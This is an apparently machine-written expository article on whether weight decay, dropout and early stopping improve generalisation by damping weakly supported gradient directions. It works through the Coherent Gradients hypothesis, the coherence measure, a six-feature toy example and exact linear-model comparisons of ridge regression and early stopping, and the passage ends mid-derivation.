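# Do weight decay, dropout and early stopping work by damping weakly supported gradient directions?

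## Gradients, the generalisation gap and the three regularisers

Regularisation means changing training to help a model do well on data outside its training set. Weight decay, dropout and early stopping are three of the most common forms in neural networks. Weight decay is traditionally explained as keeping weights small, dropout as keeping units from depending on one another, and early stopping as halting training before the network fits noise. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) proposed one explanation for all three. Gradient descent combines examples, so each training step moves the network in some directions that many examples support and in others that only a few support. Their explanation, the damping claim, is that the three methods improve generalisation by reducing movement in the weakly supported directions.

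### Gradients and the training step

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters or weights. Training requires $m$ labelled examples and a loss, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the label and close to zero when the output is right. Here $w$ is the list of all parameters, and $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on example $i$. The training loss is the mean of $\ell_i(w)$ over the $m$ examples.

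A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than training examples. Such a network can usually fit any labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a two-layer network with $2m + d$ weights can produce any chosen outputs on $m$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, this is about 102,000 weights. The small image classifier they trained on such images had 1,649,402 weights.

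The per-example gradient $g_i(w)$ is the gradient of $\ell_i$ with respect to the parameters. It has one entry per parameter and points in the direction in which the loss on example $i$ rises fastest, so a small step against it is the best local move for that example, whatever it does to the others. Plain gradient descent follows the average gradient instead:

$$g(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i(w), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g(w_t).$$

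Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the version usually used, replaces the full average with the average over a small random batch. Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that the examples interact only in this update, so any tendency of gradient descent to find patterns common to many examples must come from the averaging.

A direction in parameter space is strongly supported when the gradients of many examples agree along it, and weakly supported when the average gradient along it comes from only one or a few examples. If 1,000 examples each have a gradient component of 1 along a direction, the average is 1, and removing one example leaves it at 1. If one example has a component of 1 and the other 999 have 0, the average is 0.001, and removing that example reduces it to 0. An average of 0.001 moves the parameters slowly, but the gradient persists until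 the network fits the example. Given enough steps, the network can memorise the example by changing parameters in a way that helps no other example.

### The gap and the test loss

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, define the population risk of a model as its expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution that produced the training data. Nobody can compute this directly, so in practice the test loss, the mean loss on held-out examples, stands in for it. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. (Hardt and colleagues subtract the other way round, which changes only the sign.) With accuracy the order flips to training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a positive gap always means better performance on the training data. Rearranged, the definition reads

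$$\text{test loss} = \text{training loss} + \text{generalisation gap}.$$

A smaller gap therefore does not guarantee a better model, because a method can also close the gap by fitting the training data worse. Chatterjee and Zielinski mention the limiting case of an untrained network, which has no gap but is useless. They say that their theory concerns the gap and not the test loss itself, which limits what a practitioner could learn from a confirmed prediction about the gap.

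One of the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues ran on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, shows the difference. With no regulariser, their network reached 99.53% training accuracy and 59.80% test accuracy, a gap of 39.73 percentage points. With weight decay alone, it reached 90.60% and 67.18%, a gap of 23.42 points. The gap narrowed by 16.31 points, 7.38 from higher test accuracy and 8.93 from lower training accuracy. Weight decay helped, but the change in the gap alone would overstate the benefit by a factor of about two, because more than half of that change came from a worse fit to the training images.

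A simpler experiment turned the gap into a puzzle. Zhang and colleagues trained their small classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. With the true labels and no regularisers, it reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. They then replaced the true labels with random ones, without changing the architecture, the optimiser or its settings. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes.

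*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this is a problem for the classical account, in which a small gap reflects a model class too simple to fit noise. Such a model class would have had a high training error on random labels, but the network had almost none. Capacity cannot explain why the gap is small with real labels and huge with random ones, because it is the same in both runs. The usual regularisers cannot explain the difference by themselves either, since the network generalises fairly well without them and can often fit random labels with them. The remaining candidate is how training interacts with the particular data, and one way to study that interaction is to examine per-example gradients.

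### The three update rules

Weight decay, in its textbook form, adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, known as an L2 penalty. The training loss gains a term $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, whose gradient is $\lambda w$, and the step becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\big(g(w_t) + \lambda w_t\big) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\, g(w_t).$$

Weight decay gets its name from the right-hand side, where each step multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one and then subtracts the usual gradient term. The strength of the pull towards zero depends on the weight's current size, not on the data.

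Penalty and shrinkage are interchangeable only for plain gradient descent and its stochastic version. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that they differ for adaptive optimisers such as Adam. For each parameter Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $\hat m_t$, and of the squared gradient, $\hat v_t$, and it divides the first average by the square root of the other. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient goes through the same division, and weights with a history of large gradients decay less than the rest. The remedy, AdamW, applies the decay separately:

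$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} - \eta\lambda\, w_t,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write the rule in this form and give $\lambda = 0.1$ as the usual default for training language models. At a learning rate of 0.0003, say, that removes 0.003% of each weight per step. Loshchilov and Hutter do not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, so a coefficient of 0.1 in their notation is a much stronger decay. Nor is the form of the rule settled: *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports steadier weights and gradients when the coefficient $\lambda$ itself varies in proportion to the learning rate.

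Under plain gradient descent, each weight moves in proportion to its average gradient, so movement in weakly supported directions is slow. Adam's division also rescales each weight's step by that weight's gradient history, so a weight with a small but steady gradient can move as fast as one with a large gradient. A damping argument that assumes proportional steps therefore does not carry over to Adam unchanged.

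Dropout acts on activations, the numbers that the units of one layer pass to the next. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced the original version, which randomly omits each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time a training example is presented. At test time, the network uses all the units and halves their outgoing weights to compensate. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) presented the method as an alternative to averaging the predictions of many large networks, which reduces overfitting but takes too much computation.

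Current software makes the correction during training. PyTorch's *Dropout*, the implementation in a widely used programming library, replaces each activation $h_k$ with

$$\tilde h_k = \frac{r_k}{1-p}\,h_k, \qquad r_k = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p,\\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p,\end{cases}$$

and does nothing at evaluation. With $p = 0.5$ the surviving activations double, so the average of $\tilde h_k$ over the random draws is still $h_k$. The optimiser then follows the gradient of the loss as computed with the altered activations. In that computation the weights into and out of a dropped unit receive no gradient from the example in question, so dropout changes the per-example gradients themselves before any averaging takes place.

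Early stopping leaves the step as it is and changes only which parameters the user keeps. The user sets aside a validation set, measures the loss on it at intervals during training, and keeps the parameters from the best point:

$$\hat w = w_{t^*}, \qquad t^* = \arg\min_t L_{\text{val}}(w_t).$$

In practice, training usually stops once the validation loss has failed to improve for a fixed number of checks. This requires setting aside data for validation. In small-sample experiments in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), the validation set was as large as the training set, at 2,000 images each. Because the validation set is also used to pick the model, its loss makes the result look slightly too good. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own figures and say that a rigorous claim of benefit from early stopping needs a separate test set that wasn't used to choose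 the stopping point.

### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Researchers do not agree on which of these methods to call explicit. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) describes networks trained with no penalty, no dropout and no weight decay that still did not overfit as they grew, and suggests that the optimisation itself was introducing "implicit regularization". Chatterjee and Zielinski follow this usage, calling weight decay and dropout explicit regularisers and the tendency of gradient descent to find solutions that generalise on its own the implicit bias. Zhang and colleagues also count weight decay and dropout as explicit but call early stopping implicit. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), Rudoler, Tan and colleagues count only weight decay, of the three, as explicit and group dropout with early stopping.

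Dropout is hard to classify because it has two effects, as *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) showed. Dropout's rescaling preserves the average activation but not the average loss, because the loss is not a linear function of the activations. Dropout therefore changes the objective, which Wei and colleagues call its explicit effect. The random draws also add noise to every training step, which they call the implicit effect. To separate the two, they averaged the loss over several draws per example, which keeps the objective the same but reduces the noise. Validation performance on language modelling got worse, and it recovered when they added matching noise back.

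Chatterjee and Zielinski's terminology is convenient for the damping claim. They call weight decay and dropout explicit regularisers and use "implicit" for the bias of gradient descent itself. Early stopping falls between the two, because it is a deliberate choice, like a penalty, but affects the path through parameter space without changing the objective. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this distinction by separating penalties from step sizes and stopping times. The distinction is less clear in simple cases such as least-squares regression, where stopping gradient descent at a given step gives exactly the solution of a problem with a quadratic penalty, and the penalty weakens as training continues.

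### Two meanings of "unstable"

Chatterjee and Zielinski call weakly supported directions unstable, in the sense of algorithmic stability, which is how little the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. Hardt and colleagues define this precisely. A training procedure is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets that differ in one example, the two resulting models have expected losses within $\epsilon$ of each other on every possible example. They show that the expected generalisation gap of such a procedure is at most $\epsilon$. If we replace one training example with a fresh one and retrain, the expected loss on the removed example changes by at most $\epsilon$. The removed example is now an unseen draw from the same distribution, so on average, losses on seen and unseen examples differ by at most $\epsilon$. The result does not bound the training loss,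 which can be high even for a perfectly stable procedure, such as one that ignores its data.

In optimisation, "unstable" usually describes steps that are too large for the curvature of the loss. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, work through the simplest case, a quadratic loss in one variable with curvature $a$. With learning rate $\eta$, each gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta a$. When $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$, so every step overshoots by more than the last. If the curvature is 20, a learning rate of 0.09 gives a factor of $-0.8$ and the iterates converge, while 0.11 gives $-1.2$ and they diverge. In real networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, Cohen and colleagues found that the largest curvature tends to climb to about $2/\eta$ and stay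 near it, a regime they named the edge of stability. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) treats the phenomenon as well established, and *The Road Taken* (2026) finds that the exact threshold depends on the optimiser.

A direction can be unstable in either sense without the other. If the loss of every example curves steeply along a direction, large steps there diverge, even though removing one example would change almost nothing. If only one example's loss curves along a direction, the training loss has $1/m$ of that curvature, so steps there are numerically stable, but the direction disappears if that example is removed. The damping claim concerns only this sensitivity to single examples. Chatterjee and Zielinski encountered both senses in one experiment, using a variant of gradient descent that clips outlying per-example gradients. Overfitting fell, as they expect from greater algorithmic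 stability, but under heavy clipping training accuracy sometimes dropped after a certain point, which they attributed to "optimization instability" of uncertain cause.

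## The argument that regularisers damp weakly supported directions

The damping claim grew out of a broader hypothesis about why gradient descent generalises. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) began with a comparison to decision trees, which classify an example through a series of splits on its features. Decision trees can also fit random labels, for reasons that are well understood. The usual algorithm groups similar examples together and gives an example its own leaf when it finds no similar ones. A tree that fits random labels is therefore much larger than one that fits real labels, and it generalises badly. Chatterjee proposed that gradient descent similarly fits examples through common patterns where they exist and individually where they don't.

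### The Coherent Gradients hypothesis

Chatterjee sets out the mechanism in four steps:

1. Similar examples have similar gradients, and dissimilar examples have dissimilar ones.
2. The overall gradient is a sum, so it is strongest in directions where the per-example gradients reinforce each other.
3. Parameters change in proportion to the gradient, so they change fastest in those directions.
4. Training therefore favours changes that help many examples at once over changes that help one or a few.

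Step 2 is arithmetic and step 3 is the update rule of plain gradient descent, so any empirical content must come from step 1. Which examples count as similar changes during training, because gradients depend on the current parameters. In a randomly initialised network, two images that differ in the brightness of a few pixels have similar gradients, but an image and a shifted copy of it may not. *Weak and Strong Gradient Directions* (Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee, 2020) calls examples similar if their gradients are similar. Step 1 is then true by definition, and the empirical claim becomes that real data produce many aligned gradients while random data produce few.

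Chatterjee illustrates the mechanism with two training examples, $a$ and $b$. The gradient of each has two perpendicular parts of about equal length, as if the network had two equally good ways to fit it. One part, $g_{ab}$, is common to both examples. The other parts, $g_{a_1}$ and $g_{b_1}$, belong to one example each and are perpendicular to each other. The sum is

$$g_a + g_b = g_{a_1} + 2\,g_{ab} + g_{b_1}.$$

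The shared part appears twice in this sum, so a small step against the sum lowers the loss on $a$ in proportion to $\|g_{a_1}\|^2 + 2\|g_{ab}\|^2$, and two thirds of the improvement comes from the shared part. Without $b$, the shared part of the average would be unchanged, but $g_{b_1}$ would disappear.

The initial parameters are random and independent of the training data. Steps in strongly supported directions keep them almost independent of any single example, but a step in a weakly supported direction makes them depend on one or a few examples, and all later gradients then depend on those examples too. As such steps accumulate, algorithmic stability deteriorates and the generalisation gap can grow. The argument gives no threshold for how weak a direction must be before it matters. Zielinski and colleagues described the hypothesis in 2020 as "only a qualitative theory at this point";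 Chatterjee and Zielinski later derived a bound on the gap from it.

The hypothesis also differs from the more familiar account in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017), which concluded that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise. Zielinski and colleagues answer that networks find common patterns first, and that these happen to be simple in most cases. To test whether some images are easy in themselves, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on a single ImageNet image at a time. They used 500 images that networks reliably learn early and 500 that networks reliably learn late. The early ones took 43.12 steps on average and the late ones 40.76, a difference that was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that an image's difficulty depends on the other training examples, but the test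 is weak because a network trained on only one image can fit it, whatever it contains, by giving every input the same label.

### A six-feature example

Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate the argument with two datasets, L ("real") and M ("random"). Each has six input features, four training examples and one held-out example.

| Example | Features in L | Features in M | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
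| 2 | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1) | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 5 (held out) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0) | −1 |

Each of the first five features predicts the label of one example only. In L the sixth feature predicts the label of all five, and in M it is always zero. The model is linear, $w \cdot x$, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(y - w \cdot x)^2$, and training starts from $w = 0$. By symmetry, the error has the same size $r$ on all four training examples at every step. On L, example 1 pushes the weights in the direction $r\,(1,0,0,0,0,1)$, example 2 in the direction $r\,(0,1,0,0,0,1)$, and so on. The average pushes, which are minus the average gradients, are

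$$-g_L = r\left(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, 0, 1\right), \qquad -g_M = r\left(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, 0, 0\right).$$

On L the average gradient is four times as strong on the shared feature as on any individual feature, and the shared weight stays four times as large as any individual weight throughout training. Only the shared weight can help with the held-out example, because no training example has the fifth feature. On M the model fits each of the four training examples separately, and no weight can help with the fifth, so it predicts 0.

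In this example, damping would be complete if gradient descent used the median of the four per-example gradients for each feature instead of their average. The four pushes on an individual feature are $r, 0, 0, 0$, so their median is 0, while the pushes on the shared feature are all $r$. On L, only the shared weight would move. On M, no weight would move, so the model would learn nothing and the gap would be zero.

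The calculation depends on the choice of coordinates. All four examples' gradients have equal components along the direction in which the first four weights rise equally, even on M, where the examples have nothing in common. Judged by agreement, that direction is strongly supported. In a large dataset the agreement would be faint, because only a small part of each example's gradient would lie along the direction. Still, "weakly supported" has a clear meaning only after someone chooses which directions to count, and Chatterjee and Zielinski's methods count individual parameters.

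In deeper models, the advantage of the shared feature compounds. Chatterjee and Zielinski replace each weight with a product of two weights, $u_j w_j$, as if the feature passed through two layers, and start them all at 0.01. The gradient on $u_j$ is proportional to $w_j$, and the gradient on $w_j$ to $u_j$, so as each weight grows, the other grows faster. At their learning rate of 0.1, the two shared weights initially grow by about 10% per step and the individual ones by 2.5%. After 30 steps, the product for the shared feature is more than 60 times that for an individual one, while in the one-layer model the ratio never exceeds four.

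### Coherence

To apply the idea to real networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski needed a measure of how far the per-example gradients agree. A small step of size $\eta$ against the average gradient lowers the average loss by about $\eta\|g\|^2$. If each example could take its own separate step, the average fall would be $\eta$ times the mean of $\|g_i\|^2$. Coherence, $\alpha$, is the ratio of the real improvement to this ideal one:

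$$\alpha = \frac{\|g\|^2}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|g_i\|^2}.$$

It lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if all the gradients are identical, $1/m$ if they are all at right angles, and 0 if they cancel out. Chatterjee and Zielinski interpret $m$ times this value as the number of examples that an average example helps at a given step, including itself.

On L, each per-example gradient has squared length $2r^2$, and the average gradient has squared length $4 \times \frac{1}{16}r^2 + r^2 = \frac{5}{4}r^2$. The coherence $\alpha$ is therefore $5/8$. Each example helps 2.5 examples, because it helps itself fully and each of the other three by half, since half of its squared gradient length lies on the shared feature. On M, the squared lengths are $r^2$ for each per-example gradient and $\frac{1}{4}r^2$ for the average, so $\alpha = 1/4$ and each example helps only itself.

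More generally, suppose that each gradient has a common part and a part of its own at right angles to everything else. If the common part makes up a share $f$ of the squared length, then

$$\alpha = \frac{1 + (m-1)f}{m}.$$

With 50,000 examples and a common share of 0.1%, each example helps about 51 examples, although $\alpha$ is only about 0.001. A low $\alpha$ can therefore go with substantial shared learning, which matters because measured values on real data are far below 1. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) uses a similar split into common and individual parts, but applies it to curvature. It reports that a group of outlying examples lost its advantage in training when its members lay equally far out but in random directions. Agreement between gradients mattered there too, but it affected which examples the network learns, not the gap.

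A single coherence value for a whole network can also mislead, which is why Chatterjee and Zielinski call the measure "a blunt instrument". They trained a small two-layer network on M and found a coherence of $1/4$ in the lower layer, which does the memorising, and 1 in the upper layer, where all the examples push the weights the same way. The whole network's coherence is an average over layers, weighted by each layer's share of the squared gradient length. With equal shares it would be $5/8$, the same as for the linear model on L, even though this network has only memorised.

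### What the hypothesis implies for each regulariser

Chatterjee and Zielinski describe weight decay as a "background force" that pushes every parameter towards zero, a value that does not depend on the data. They argue that the training examples overcome this force and move the parameter only in strongly supported directions. This would help stability, since a weight that stays at zero is the same whichever example one replaces.

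Weight decay in its textbook form has no threshold, however, although the wording, taken literally, describes one. The pull on a weight is $\lambda$ times its current value, so a weight at zero has no pull on it and starts to move under any gradient, however weak. It stops where pull and push balance. If the examples pushed the shared weight with a constant strength of 1 and an individual weight with 0.25, then with $\lambda = 0.1$ the weights would settle at 10 and 2.5, which is still a ratio of four to one. (A penalty on the absolute size of the weights would create a real threshold, because its pull does not fade near zero.) In actual training the pushes weaken as the network fits the examples, so it takes calculation and experiment to find out whether weight decay holds back weakly supported directions more than others.

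The argument has two versions for early stopping. In Chatterjee's earlier version, strong gradients reduce the loss quickly, so a short run benefits from them and leaves the weak ones little time to have an effect. In Chatterjee and Zielinski's version, once the network has fitted most examples, their gradients become negligible and the few remaining examples dominate the average gradient. Further training then follows those few examples, which reduces stability.

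We can quantify the later version with the formula for coherence. If a fraction $p$ of the examples have non-zero gradients, $\alpha$ for the whole set is $p$ times its value among those examples. Suppose a network has fitted 990 of 1,000 examples, so their gradients are zero, and the remaining ten have gradients at right angles to one another. Coherence is $1/10$ among the ten and $1/1{,}000$ over the full set, which is the same as for a dataset of 1,000 examples in which no example helps any other. The six-feature example cannot show this effect, because the model fits its four training examples at exactly the same rate.

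Other researchers have found the order of events that this argument requires. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) reports that a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the overall gradient once the network classifies the regular ones correctly. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, observe that networks tend to learn highly memorised examples later than less memorised ones. Neither observation establishes that late movement opens the gap. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* also quotes Chatterjee and Zielinski, who themselves wrote in 2020 that the connection between gradient alignment and generalisation "is complicated".

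Chatterjee and Zielinski do not explain, in the main text or the appendices, how dropout would damp weakly supported directions. They name dropout alongside weight decay and early stopping when they write that existing techniques "may be viewed through this lens". Otherwise they mention it only to classify it or to note that they left it out of their experiments. Chatterjee's earlier paper does not discuss dropout.

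It is also not obvious how dropout would damp weakly supported directions. Dropout omits units at random, regardless of how many examples support the weights around them, so any preference for damping these directions would have to arise indirectly. Some suggestive evidence comes from work independent of the hypothesis, in which Arpit and colleagues found that well-tuned explicit regularisation, such as dropout, could make it harder for networks to fit noise without harming generalisation on real data. This result would follow from the damping claim, but also from the simpler idea that dropout makes all fitting harder and affects noise most because noise takes more fitting.

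### The case against small norms and flat minima

Two older explanations compete with this one. One is that gradient descent generalises because it finds solutions with a small norm, meaning that the sum of the squared weights is small. This is close to the traditional reason for using weight decay. The other is that it generalises because it finds flat minima, where the training loss barely changes when the weights move a little. Chatterjee and Zielinski reject both as fundamental explanations, for overlapping reasons.

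They argue that small norms are an incomplete explanation of generalisation, because one still has to explain why gradient descent finds small weights on real data and large ones on random data. Some attempts to complete the explanation bound the generalisation gap by the norm of the weights, but this norm typically grows with the number of training examples, so the bounds predict a larger gap from more data. Flatness is a similarly incomplete explanation, since one must also explain why gradient descent tends to find flat regions.

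Rescaling is another problem for both. Many networks use units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every prediction the same but changes the norm. Similar changes can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without affecting generalisation.

Proponents also want one explanation to cover the whole of training. An untrained network has no generalisation gap, whatever its norm, and a network stopped halfway is not at a minimum, so the flatness of a minimum cannot explain its gap. Yet stopping early typically makes the gap smaller, so the properties of the final solution cannot fully explain generalisation. Linear regression is the simplest counterexample to the flatness explanation, because the curvature of its loss is the same everywhere and good and bad solutions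 are therefore equally flat. The six-feature data are a counterexample to the small-norm explanation, because the median method's solution on L generalises better than the solution with the smallest norm.

In their view, how the minima of different examples relate to each other matters more. They would expect better generalisation if each example's loss had a sharp minimum in the same place than if the minima were shallow but in different places. They allow that flatness of the overall loss may result from this agreement between examples, and that coherent gradients may explain why training drifts towards flat or small-norm solutions.

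The rescaling objection is weaker than it looks, because rescaling also changes $\alpha$. Multiplying a layer's weights by 10 makes its gradients ten times smaller, and dividing them by 10 does the opposite. In the earlier example of the two-layer network on M with equal gradient shares, scaling up the memorising layer and scaling down the other would raise overall coherence from $5/8$ to almost 1 without changing any predictions. Chatterjee and Zielinski could reply that gradient descent takes different steps after such a change, so a theory about its steps may depend on the scaling. But defenders of small norms could give the same reply, because the effect of weight decay also depends on the scaling.

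These objections concern why gradient descent generalises without explicit regularisers. One could accept all of them and still believe that weight decay helps by keeping the weights small.

### Three claims that are easy to merge

The case for the damping claim combines three separate propositions, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One proposition is that movement in weakly supported directions causes the generalisation gap. The stability argument makes this plausible, but Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that a model can generalise well with low coherence if it has many training examples or trains only briefly. Strongly supported directions can also be unhelpful. When Zielinski and colleagues trained on noisy labels, test accuracy rose and then fell. They conjecture that the network was learning wrong patterns supported by several mislabelled examples that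 happened to agree.

The claim that damping these directions shrinks the gap needs a separate test. Researchers can test it without a standard regulariser by replacing the average gradient with a robust one. Zielinski and colleagues consider gradients of the form $g_i = c + u_i$, where $c$ is common to all the examples and each $u_i$ affects parameters that no other example affects. The ordinary average is $c + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i u_i$, whereas a parameter-by-parameter median over enough examples is just $c$, so in this idealised case the median removes the weakly supported part by construction. A smaller gap under such a method would show that damping works, although the method might shrink the gap only by preventing the model from fitting, as the "random" data illustrate.

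The damping claim is of practical interest because it includes the proposition that weight decay, dropout and early stopping damp weakly supported directions. This proposition does not follow from the other two. Weight decay might shrink the generalisation gap by reducing movement in all directions equally, and dropout might shrink it in a way unrelated to how many examples agree. A direct test would compare how far the parameters move in weakly supported directions with and without each regulariser, at the same training loss, so that a general slowdown would not be mistaken for selective damping.

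The main experiments behind the hypothesis were not designed to test this argument. Chatterjee trained without explicit regularisers, Zielinski and colleagues switched off weight decay in their ImageNet runs, and Chatterjee and Zielinski measured coherence with both weight decay and dropout off. This made sense for studying gradient descent on its own, but those runs cannot show what weight decay or dropout does to weakly supported directions. Early stopping is a partial exception, because an ordinary training curve records the gap between training and test performance at every point where training could have stopped.

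## Exact calculations in linear models

For a linear model with squared loss, we can calculate exactly how weight decay, early stopping and dropout change each weight. We can therefore compare them at equal training loss, which the main experiments did not do. On the six-feature data, weight decay and early stopping shrink all the weights by the same factor, while dropout shifts weight towards the individual features. Weight decay and early stopping become selective when one label is wrong, but on these data this does not improve the prediction for a new example.

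### How much of each direction training fits

Let $X$ be the matrix with one training input per row and $y$ the list of labels. The training loss is $\frac{1}{2m}\|Xw-y\|^2$, and the average gradient is $Cw - b$, with $C = X^\top X/m$ and $b = X^\top y/m$. The matrix $C$ is the averaged data covariance, except that the formula does not subtract the mean. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and training proceeds independently along each one. The eigenvalue $\mu$ of a direction $v$ is the mean of $(x_i \cdot v)^2$ over the $m$ training examples.

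Take one direction with $\mu > 0$. Let $c^*$ be the coordinate that gradient descent reaches along it after unlimited training from zero, and $c_t$ the coordinate after $t$ steps. The average gradient along the direction is $\mu(c_t - c^*)$, so each step multiplies the remaining distance by $1-\eta\mu$, and

$$c_t = \big[1-(1-\eta\mu)^t\big]\,c^*.$$

With weight decay, training ends where the gradient and the pull towards zero cancel, at $\mu(c - c^*) + \lambda c = 0$. This gives

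$$c = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\,c^*.$$

These two fractions are the filters of early stopping and weight decay. For small eigenvalues they are about $\eta t\mu$ and $\mu/\lambda$, so the natural way to match a stopping time $t$ to a penalty $\lambda$ is to set $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. With this match and a small learning rate, the early-stopping filter is close to $1-e^{-\mu/\lambda}$.

| $\mu/\lambda$ | Share fitted under weight decay | Share fitted under early stopping |
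|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 63.2% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 100.0% |

Both methods hold back directions with small eigenvalues more than directions with large ones. This matches the damping claim only where features have similar sizes, as in the six-feature data, because an eigenvalue depends on a feature's size as well as on how many examples contain it. Suppose one feature has size 0.1 in all of 1,000 examples, and another has size 3.16 in one example and is zero in the rest. Both have a mean square of 0.01. If they are uncorrelated, both methods fit the same share of each, although 1,000 examples support the first and only one supports the second.

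Damping directions with small eigenvalues has a standard statistical justification. If the labels contain independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, full training leaves an error of variance $\sigma^2/(m\mu)$ in the coordinate, which is large when $\mu$ is small. Shrinking the coordinate reduces this error but also shrinks any real signal along the direction. Whether damping helps therefore depends on which directions contain the signal, and this cannot be determined from the data covariance alone.

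### Early stopping against ridge regression

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty, with gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. With the match above, the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, at every stopping time and for any fixed set of inputs. The proof compares the filters one direction at a time. Early stopping never leaves more of a direction unfitted than ridge does, and it fits at most 1.2985 times as much. Squaring 1.2985 gives the bound of about 1.69.

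The same bound holds for predictions at the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues could prove it only on average over true coefficients that favour no direction. In that case, with both methods at their best settings, early stopping has between 1 and 1.22 times the error of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio of their lowest errors was only 1.0036. For gradient descent with momentum, Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022) found a ratio of at most 1.035 with both methods at their best settings, in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*.

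Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, removed the restriction on the true coefficients. They assumed that the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, that the ratio of signal to noise is bounded, and that the inputs meet some technical conditions. For every such problem and every penalty, some stopping time makes the excess risk (test error above that of the best linear predictor) of gradient descent at most a constant times that of ridge. The converse is false, because on some problems the excess risk of ridge, even with the best penalty, is larger than that of gradient descent by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size.

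This advantage comes from the difference between the two filters. Ridge leaves a share $\lambda/(\mu+\lambda)$ of every direction unfitted, and this share falls slowly as the eigenvalue $\mu$ grows, while the share that early stopping leaves falls exponentially. Early stopping can therefore hold back the directions with small eigenvalues while fitting those with large ones more fully, which matters when most of the signal lies in the directions with large eigenvalues. In one family of problems that Wu and colleagues analyse, the excess risk falls with sample size $n$ roughly as $n^{-0.89}$ for gradient descent and no faster than $n^{-0.80}$ for ridge.

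*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) reports that the best explicit penalty can be nearly statistically efficient in cases where the best early stopping cannot. This is compatible with the result above, despite appearing to contradict it, because Wu and colleagues ignore constant factors. When the true coefficients favour no direction, ridge with the right penalty is optimal, and early stopping can at best come close to it.

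Gradient descent and L2 penalties keep some of their resemblance outside least squares. Wu and colleagues cite a result that, for every smooth convex loss, the path of gradient descent and the path of L2-penalised solutions never differ by more than 45 degrees in direction, or by more than a factor of about 3.4 in length. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) gives a general recipe for such comparisons, but with coarser bounds. None of these results covers deep networks, whose losses are not convex. They also concern test error, which can be low even when the generalisation gap is not small.

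### The six-feature data under weight decay and early stopping

Chatterjee and Zielinski gave the gradients for their six-feature example and plotted the path of plain gradient descent. The regularised solutions below are new calculations that readers can check by hand. Flipping the signs of both the inputs and labels of examples 2, 3 and 5 makes every label 1 without changing any loss or gradient. Each training example in dataset L then has a 1 in its own feature and a 1 in the shared feature. Let $a$ be the weight on each of the four individual features and $s$ the weight on the shared one. The model predicts $a+s$ for every training example and $s$ for the held-out example.

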